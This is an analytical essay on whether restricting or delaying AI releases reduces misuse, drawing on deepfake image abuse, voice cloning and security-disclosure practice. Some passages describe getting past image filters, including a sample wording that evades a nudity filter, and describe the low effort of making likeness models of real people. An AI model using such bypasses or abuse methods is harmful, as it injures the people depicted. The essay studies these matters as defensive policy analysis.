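Image generators provide a better test, because people wanted to abuse them from the start. In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which made realistic pictures from written descriptions. The company ran the model on its own servers, removed sexual pictures from the training data, blocked celebrities' names and explicit prompts, and checked the results for nudity. Users had to register, and OpenAI suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some nudity past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people.

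Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion four months later. The model had a filter that users could delete, and its training data was a huge collection of internet pictures that included pornography and child abuse material. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach an image model what somebody looked like from three to five photographs. Others soon trained versions of Stable Diffusion on pornography and built interfaces that needed no technical skill. Early abusers had mostly depicted celebrities, but a few pictures from a social media account were now enough to depict anyone.

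Commercial undressing services grew quickly afterwards. Graphika, a research company cited by Kamachee and colleagues, counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. Links advertising the services on social platforms had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of that year.

OpenAI's restrictions seem to have kept abuse of its own product fairly low, but they delayed general access to realistic image generators by only four months. The comparison does not isolate the effect of publishing weights, since DALL-E 2 also had cleaner training data and better filters. Hosting a model is not enough by itself to prevent abuse, as the later case of Grok showed.

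Stability AI's next versions allow a closer comparison, because the same company published the weights each time. It filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. After users complained, it seems to have trained the next model, SDXL, on such images again. Kamachee and colleagues counted the altered versions of each model tagged as sexual on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models.

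| Model | Sexual variants on Civitai | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 |

Kamachee and colleagues see this as strong support for filtering, but acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed. The last column may give another reason for caution. Stable Diffusion 2 had 20 sexual variants for every 100 others, but it had only about 930 others, compared with about 75,700 for its predecessor. It had 99.5% fewer sexual variants than its predecessor, but also almost 99% fewer of the others. Hobbyists had largely rejected the model, partly because of the filtering.

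Users could reject the filtered model because the unfiltered version was still available, and Stability AI could not recall it. A filtered model that nobody uses does not reduce abuse. Filtering would have been much more valuable in August 2022, before there was a good open alternative.

### Counting altered models

Most people who adapt an image model now make a *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that teaches the model a style or a face, instead of retraining the whole model. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute counted add-ons and other variants that depict real people. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate set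 of 2,083 deepfake models that the researchers identified by hand, 96% depicted women.

Making one of these add-ons takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer. Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when another company, Black Forest Labs, released a better open model called Flux. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons uploaded to Civitai depicted identifiable people. The jump suggests that a new release can increase abuse even when older tools can already be used for it. However, Hawkins and colleagues could not tell how many uploaders would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion.

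These numbers count models and downloads, and one download can lead to thousands of pictures or none. Many of the pictures may be harmless. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a newer count, found 23,947 models advertised for harmful purposes on eight sites up to May 2026. The total includes models for pornography of invented people and for copyright infringement, and it counts each version and copy separately. Only 935 of the models advertised likenesses of real people. That figure is lower than the Oxford count because Wang and colleagues searched for terms such as "nudify", which would miss ordinary celebrity models, so it does not show that models of real people had almost disappeared.

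In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people ask others to make fake sexual images. They identified 24,105 fake pictures and videos. A commercial detector attributed about 42% of the pictures to the Stable Diffusion family of open models and two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba.

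Private individuals made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues attribute the change partly to easier tools, which is plausible. They also note that MrDeepFakes, the focus of much of the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets, so some of the difference must come from comparing it with a site that allowed private individuals.

### What users did after Civitai's ban

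Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described the site as a critical resource for people making non-consensual pornography. The ban would not have reduced abuse if these people could all have switched to an equally good alternative.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a general site for AI models. That is about one in seven of the celebrity models the Oxford researchers had counted. Hugging Face left some of the re-uploaded models up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

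Others survived through CivArchive, a site that indexes copies stored elsewhere and has no published content policy. Wang and colleagues saw models move there in large numbers on 24 April 2025, the day after an earlier tightening of Civitai's rules. About 12% of the models in their whole collection were still available after their original host banned them. This figure does not measure how often banned models survive, because the collection could not include models that had vanished everywhere.

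Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied sharing on 4chan and Reddit. Between June and November 2025 they found 156 add-ons on 4chan for depicting 141 female celebrities, so the ban had not ended the sharing. People also shared files through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging apps. Because the data begin after the ban, they cannot show whether sharing rose or fell.

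The same study gives a reason to think that not everyone found a substitute. Medeiros and colleagues linked 56% of the cases in which a newcomer began making fake images to help from an "educator", a forum member who writes guides and solves other people's technical problems. People who need this much help are likely to find scattered archived files harder to use than a searchable library. Those who had already downloaded the models could keep using them, and those who knew how to make an add-on could replace a missing one in 15 minutes.

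Kamachee and colleagues use a similar argument against developers who say safeguards are pointless now that unsafe models are public. They think making abuse harder reduces it even when it cannot prevent it. The evidence from Civitai is consistent with this, but nobody has measured how many fewer pictures people made.

### Voice Engine and its rivals

OpenAI held back voice cloning for longer than it did GPT-2. Its Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company first used it in September 2023 to give ChatGPT a few voices based on professional actors. Two months later it offered developers six preset voices. It previewed custom voices in March 2024 but let only selected customers use them, and its next speech models for developers again offered only preset voices.

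By late 2026 OpenAI had loosened these limits a little. It lets any developer create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. Only customers it considers eligible can clone a voice from a recording, and they can make at most 20. The speaker must read a set consent sentence in a voice that matches the sample. Most people who want a pleasant voice for an app can therefore get one without imitating anybody.

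Fraudsters could use other voice-cloning tools while a model was held back. Most of the rival products Consumer Reports examined in 2025 had no technical check on consent, and copies of Microsoft's VibeVoice were still available after Microsoft withdrew it.

OpenAI's caution probably prevented little fraud overall, unless its tool would have been much more convincing or easier to use than the others. It did keep OpenAI from supplying the tool for such fraud, which matters for the company's responsibility and reputation but does not protect a parent who loses money to a voice made with another product.

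### The harm a release adds

People debating open models had often confused the total harm from a kind of abuse with the harm that one release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed focusing on *marginal risk*, the harm with the release minus the harm without it, given the tools and defences that already exist. The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on the alternative, which might be not releasing the model at all or offering it only on the developer's own servers.

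Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. The table applies them to a new image editor, using one abusive request that a filter can recognise and one that it can't.

| Step | A fake nude of a colleague | A beach picture with an unwilling colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A user with one photograph and no skill | The same user |
| Existing risk | Undressing sites and downloadable models | Ordinary photo editors and other image generators |
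| Existing defences | Criminal law, and removal by platforms | Harassment law, if he goes on to harass her |
| Harm the editor adds | Large, if it is easier to use than an undressing site | Smaller, unless it also supplies her photographs |
| Possible new defences | Checking finished pictures for nudity | Asking her |
| Main uncertainty | How many users would have gone elsewhere | How often such pictures cause harm |

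Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. In their own analysis, they found little added risk from open models that look for security flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable added risk for fake intimate images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older methods. But open models could learn a particular person's appearance and took much less skill to use. This second finding is more persuasive because several of the authors worked for organisations that publish open models.

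They also thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, some of which ran on a phone, but feasible to crack down on models tailored for abuse. Civitai's ban a year later was roughly the kind of crackdown they meant.

A new tool can increase abuse even if existing tools can already do the same thing. Suppose that 10,000 people are tempted each month to make a fake nude of somebody they know. The existing tools are on disreputable paid websites, so only 100 people go through with it, making five pictures each for a total of 500. Then a free editor with weak filters appears inside an app they all use. Of the original 100 people, 80 switch to the editor, and another 400 people start using it, also making five pictures each. The total rises to 2,500 a month, so the editor adds 2,000 pictures.

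The editor's records would include 2,400 pictures, 400 of which the 80 switchers would have made anyway, so counting abuse on one service overstates what its release added. But if the provider blocked every nude, the 80 switchers would return to the websites, while most of the other 400 users would give up. The block would prevent most of the pictures even though it would stop hardly any of the determined abusers.

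Real cases suggest that this kind of convenience matters. Grok made undressing pictures at about 85 times the average rate of five leading deepfake sites, all of which already offered the capability. It was free, many people already had X open, and its account posted the result where the victim's friends could see it and other users could copy the idea. A social network can also supply the photographs, as Meta's @-mention did, so the abuser doesn't have to find and upload them.

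Price matters too. Cui and colleagues found that generating a video through Wan's paid service cost about 17 times as much as generating a picture, and that running a video model at home took about three times as much graphics memory. They think this helps explain why two-thirds of the fakes on 4chan were pictures rather than videos. If so, a company that makes video generation free could cause a lot more abuse, even if it doesn't improve the technology.

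Kapoor and colleagues warn that marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and any unforeseen dangers. Developers still have to coordinate with the sites that distribute their models.

### Separating delay from rivals

The value of a delay also depends on when a rival releases something similar. If the editor in the example would add 2,000 pictures a month, and a rival launches an equally convenient one after four months, holding the editor back prevents at most 8,000 pictures. Developers rarely know when a rival will launch. OpenAI said it was unsure, before announcing GPT-2, whether and how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems.

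None of the cases above was a controlled test. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 in February 2019, and the model may have been too weak to attract abusers. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of restricting access. Civitai's ban came in the same month as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepFakes, so any of the three could explain a change in the summer of 2025. Growing public concern can also lead people to report more abuse even if the amount stays the same.

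A company could learn more by choosing at random where to launch first. Suppose it releases an editor in ten countries in June and in ten others in September, and that victims' helplines had been receiving 100 reports of fake intimate images a month from each group. Over the summer, reports rise to 160 a month in the first group and 130 in the second. The rise of 30 in both groups would be due to rivals and other general causes, and the extra 30 in the first group to the editor. Over three months, the delay would have prevented 90 reports in the second group. If a rival's editor had instead raised the second group's reports to 160 a month from July, the company's delay would have prevented none from then on.

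The comparison would be imperfect, because a man in one country can alter a picture of a woman in another, and people can disguise their location. Both would make the editor's effect look smaller than it is. But the experiment would only expose people to a tool that the company was going to release anyway.

Researchers would also need to know which tool made each reported picture. Cui and colleagues estimated this with a commercial detector, and helplines could do the same if detectors were reliable enough. Companies would have to share how many requests they blocked and whether the users then gave up, reworded the request or left. A provider cannot follow users to a rival's website, so researchers would need records from several companies or surveys of users.

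Sudden changes such as Civitai's ban and Sora's closure could provide some of this evidence without an experiment, but only if someone had already been counting abuse across several tools for months.

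## What vulnerability disclosure shows about delay

Computer-security researchers have deliberately delayed disclosing software flaws for decades, and they have kept better records of their delays than AI developers have of theirs. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program has to decide whom to tell and when, because the same description helps the program's maker fix the flaw and a criminal exploit it. OpenAI borrowed from this practice when it called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

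### From secrecy to deadlines

Someone who finds a security flaw in software can keep it secret by telling only the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) and letting them decide whether to tell the public. This gives attackers no instructions, but a vendor under no pressure may leave the flaw unfixed for years. Under full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes everything. Users can then protect themselves, perhaps by switching the program off, and embarrassment gives the vendor a reason to hurry, but attackers can use the details before a fix exists. *Coordinated disclosure* is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

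In the early 1990s the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, a clearing house for reports of software flaws, generally kept flaws secret until vendors had fixed them. Researchers who thought vendors were taking advantage of this began posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not vendors had fixed them. Some people thought this was still too slow. According to Government Technology, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

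CERT/CC has kept its 45-day deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter deadline would not realistically help. It adds that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to force vendors to act.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has long given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In early 2015 it angered Apple and Microsoft by publishing flaws they had not fixed in time, including one in Windows that Microsoft planned to repair two days later. Google then added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch scheduled, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported.

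In November 2026 Project Zero removed the grace period and announced shorter deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models have made attackers more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is working on it. The team also stopped waiting 30 days after a patch to publish details. The wait had given users time to install the patch, but attackers with AI tools can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Three days later the AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, shortened its own deadlines for similar reasons (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

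| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually sooner, decided case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |

The last column exists because secrecy does little good once attackers know about a flaw, since only users are then left unaware of it. CERT/CC and Anthropic can also allow more time when the repair requires changing a technical standard.

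### Seven months of Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of flaw in computer processors, show how disclosure works when the repair is difficult. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. Jann Horn of Project Zero found that the traces left by this early work could let one program read another's secret data, such as passwords. He reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017.

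The usual 90-day deadline would have run out at the end of August. But the flaws were in the design of chips inside most of the world's computers, so operating system makers had to write workarounds and cloud companies had to install them. Google extended the deadline, and the companies agreed to publish together on 9 January 2018.

Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were making large changes without giving a convincing reason. After the press reported this, Google published on 3 January, 216 days after Horn's report and six days earlier than planned. By then, other researchers had independently found both flaws. Companies rushed out updates, some of which slowed computers down.

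Extensions like this are rare. Google Project Zero (2019) counts 10 in 2,103 cases. If a team often granted them, every vendor would ask for one, and the team would soon have no deadline.

### What deadlines do to vendors and attackers

The best evidence on vendors comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. The flaws were not disclosed at random, so unrecorded differences between them may explain some of the effect.

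An earlier model by Arora, Telang and Xu helps explain the result. A vendor tends to patch later than would be best for everyone, because it pays for writing the patch while its customers bear much of the cost of an attack. A deadline shifts some of that cost to the vendor.

Project Zero's own figures support the same conclusion, though they have no comparison group. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years, and Security Magazine reported in 2020 that vendors were fixing 97.7% of the team's reported bugs within 90 days.

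In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attempted break-ins, to study attackers. On average, secret flaws and published but unpatched ones attracted fewer attacks than patched ones. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then declined, presumably because the patch showed attackers where to look. The jump means that a fix mainly protects people who install it quickly. It does not mean that patching made users less safe, because the honeypots recorded attempts rather than successful break-ins.

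### Why independent discovery decides what secrecy is worth

Keeping a flaw secret protects users until an attacker also finds it, which could be the next day or never. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often people find the same flaw independently, and the two best-known estimates of that rate conflict.

In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 exploits whose owners had kept the underlying flaws secret. After a year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and other open-source software. They estimated that people independently find 15–20% of flaws at least twice within a year.

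The two groups counted different things. The RAND figure leaves out anyone else who found a flaw and kept quiet, and skilled exploit writers may hold flaws that are unusually hard to find. The duplicates come from software that many people are paid to search, where two people are more likely to find the same flaw. Both figures predate AI systems that can search code for flaws. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate.

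The table shows how many of 100 flaws somebody else would find before a deadline at each annual rate, assuming the chance of discovery is the same every day. The 90% rate is an invented figure for a world in which many people run similar AI tools.

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Found within 30 days | Found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 17 | 43 |

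At the two lower rates, a 90-day deadline is nearly harmless. At a rate of 90% a year, somebody else finds 43 of the 100 flaws while the vendor is still working on fixes. Assuming a constant daily chance of rediscovery probably makes secrecy look better than it is, since *Taking Stock* found that rediscoveries of Android flaws were concentrated in the first three months.

Even so, frequent rediscovery doesn't make immediate publication the best policy. Suppose publication led the vendor to fix a flaw in 30 days. Every attacker would know about the flaw for those 30 days. With a private report and a fix on day 90, a second finder would know about it for about 21 days on average, at the 90% rediscovery rate. If the vendor could meet a private 30-day deadline, the average would be under 3 days. The calculation supports Project Zero's and Anthropic's decisions to keep the private period but shorten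 it, as long as vendors can fix flaws in time.

When a developer holds back an image editor, a rival's release of a similar tool is the equivalent of someone else independently discovering a software vulnerability. The software figures can't be used to predict how soon that release will come.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the analogy

After OpenAI delayed GPT-2, people on both sides of the debate borrowed arguments from computer security. One of the Brown students who copied the model complained that the delay lasted months, when software researchers often wait only about a month. Others said that publication would help defenders prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments depend on facts about software that may not be true of AI.

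They weigh how much publishing a discovery helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers only if they could not have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. How much defenders gain depends on whether a remedy exists, how many people will work on it and how easily it can spread.

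Defenders can fix flaws in software more easily than flaws in locks. A programmer can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

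Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits social habits. They describe criminals who telephoned a company using an imitation of a chief executive's voice. The criminals exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no company can change with an update. Detection software might catch such a call, but it could require surveillance of telephone conversations and would flag some genuine calls. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector they have access to.

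They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They don't consider the benefits of publication beyond security, which may still outweigh the harm.

One step in Shevlane and Dafoe's argument conflicts with the idea of marginal risk. A developer might say that publishing adds little harm because a rival is about to publish the same thing. They would rule out that excuse and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten laboratories each expect the other nine to publish, all ten can use the excuse to justify publishing. The rule avoids this problem, but a developer who follows it alone gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. It makes most sense where a few developers could realistically hold back together,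 and less where copies are already on thousands of computers.

### No patch for a face

Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss intimate images, but their argument applies well to abuse of people's likenesses. If a developer delays its image editor by three months, no vendor can use that time to release a patch that protects the colleague in the beach picture. The developer cannot warn her either, because it does not know whose photographs its customers will upload. It could warn the public, but about all people could do in response is post fewer pictures.

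A short delay does little for her other defences, which are detection, removal and law. A detector might show that a nude is fake, but classmates may pass it around anyway. A platform can build a removal system in advance, but it cannot search for copies of a picture before it exists. Lawmakers usually need longer than a product delay lasts, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms another year after it became law to set up their removal process.

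The attackers' side is no more encouraging. Most people with a phone are in the Goldilocks zone for a simple undressing tool, because they can use an app but could not build an image generator.

Voice cloning is a partial exception, because some of its targets are institutions. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, it urged banks that identify customers by voice to phase out the practice. A bank that learns about a convincing voice cloner six months before its release can switch to a different identity check, which is close to a software patch. Parents have no equivalent protection against a fake call from a desperate son, though a family could agree on a password.

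### Filters can be patched

The analogy works much better for a provider's safeguards. Suppose a researcher discovers that asking for a "medical reference view" gets past an image editor's nudity filter. Here there is a vendor, the provider, which can change the filter on its own servers for every user at once. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves list central control among the things that make a remedy easier to spread. If the researcher posts the wording before the provider has blocked it, abusers will copy it.

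Some providers already accept reports of this general kind. In its bug-bounty policy on the reporting site HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws in its services but asks them to coordinate the timing and to tell no one about a flaw until the company gives written permission. If a provider could withhold permission indefinitely, it could keep flaws secret in the way CERT/CC's deadline was meant to end, so a policy for filters needs a deadline too. That deadline could be short, because blocking a phrase takes less work than redesigning a processor.

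The exception for flaws already in use also applies here. In January 2026, users of X were openly asking Grok to undress women, so anyone could see which requests worked. Keeping quiet about those requests would have protected only xAI's reputation.

Disclosure still has limits. Blocking one wording may leave the underlying weakness in place, so a good report should describe the whole class of requests that get through. Nobody can patch the filter in an open-weights model that people have already downloaded, so publishing a way around it is more like publishing the master-key trick. Disclosure also cannot help with the beach picture, because the filter is not broken. The export-control exemption for disclosing flaws likewise rests on the assumption that whoever receives the report can fix them.

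### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic applied a version of coordinated disclosure to a whole model. Its general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing it to everyone, the company gave access to a group of technology and security firms under Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

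Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, and according to the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely. The delay was meant to let the partners find and fix as many flaws as possible before that happened. Unlike the colleague in the beach picture, the partners knew they were exposed, had the means to act, and could send the repairs to millions of users.

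It is less clear how well the partners used the time. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose software anyone can inspect and many companies use. Anthropic found these flaws itself, using Mythos and other Claude models, so the figures do not measure what the partners fixed in their own products. The projects had acknowledged 3,635 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some reports were only days old, and patches always lag behind reports. But about 30,000 more possible flaws were still waiting for outside review, so there were too few people to check and repair flaws. A longer delay would help only if more people joined that work.

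Anthropic also missed some of its own deadlines. In June the security company VulnCheck noted that 10 findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue, gave the maintainers another 30 days, and promised to publish them afterward. It does, however, keep a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each flaw, which outsiders can later compare with the published details. A developer that delays an image model could commit to its misuse figures in the same way, before knowing whether they will be favorable.

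A head start also divides defenders into insiders and outsiders. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes pressure to let the findings circulate from financial regulators, most of whom were outside the programme. Anthropic later replaced the programme with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a similar route in September, when it said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

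A provider of image editors could also give early access to helplines and platforms, which might test its filters and prepare their own reporting systems. But they would have no equivalent of a software patch to protect the people abusers might later depict.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

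Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without giving criminals a system to attack. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people rely on now.

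The December delay is meant to give people time to replace that cryptography. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to them by several years, to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of sensitive American networks to switch faster too.

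Withholding the methods hinders defenders less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw. A programmer usually needs the details of a flaw to repair it, but a bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail. Without the methods, however, the bank cannot judge for itself which systems to move first, and outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or look for related ones.

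Independent discovery limits how long this delay can last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though they have not said whether they found the same ones, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The delay also does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now. Anyone who later learns the methods may be able to read some of those communications, however quickly their owners switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

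The companies gave no date or condition for publishing. A fixed 90-day deadline would make little sense, since replacing cryptography across the internet takes years and CERT/CC also allows more time for changes to standards. But the companies could commit to publishing once specified critical systems have replaced their cryptography, or sooner if somebody else finds the weaknesses, and let an independent group of cryptographers review the decision every few months. Without such commitments, outsiders cannot tell a temporary delay from permanent secrecy. Outsiders also have to trust a government that intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting its own.

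### When a delay is justified

These cases suggest two requirements for holding something back. Somebody must be able to use the time to reduce the harm, and the delay must have an end date or an end condition that outsiders can recognise. Spectre and Meltdown met both, because engineers were writing workarounds and the companies had agreed on a date. Project Glasswing clearly met the first, although slow patching reduced the benefit. The December statement meets the first but has so far not met the second.

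For tools that work on people's likenesses, the developer is usually best able to use the time a delay provides. Meta could have delayed the @-mention until it had built a consent check and testers could no longer get a picture without the account owner's agreement. A voice-cloning company could wait until it can check a speaker's consent and has given banks, say, six months' warning to change their procedures. In both cases there is work to do during the delay, and outsiders can see whether it is finished.

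A plan to hold back an image editor "until society is ready" fails because it gives nobody a task and has no recognisable end. People with harmless uses would wait while the developer's rivals caught up. If a function undresses strangers in photographs, waiting would never give those people a way to protect themselves, so the developer has to decide whether to offer it at all.
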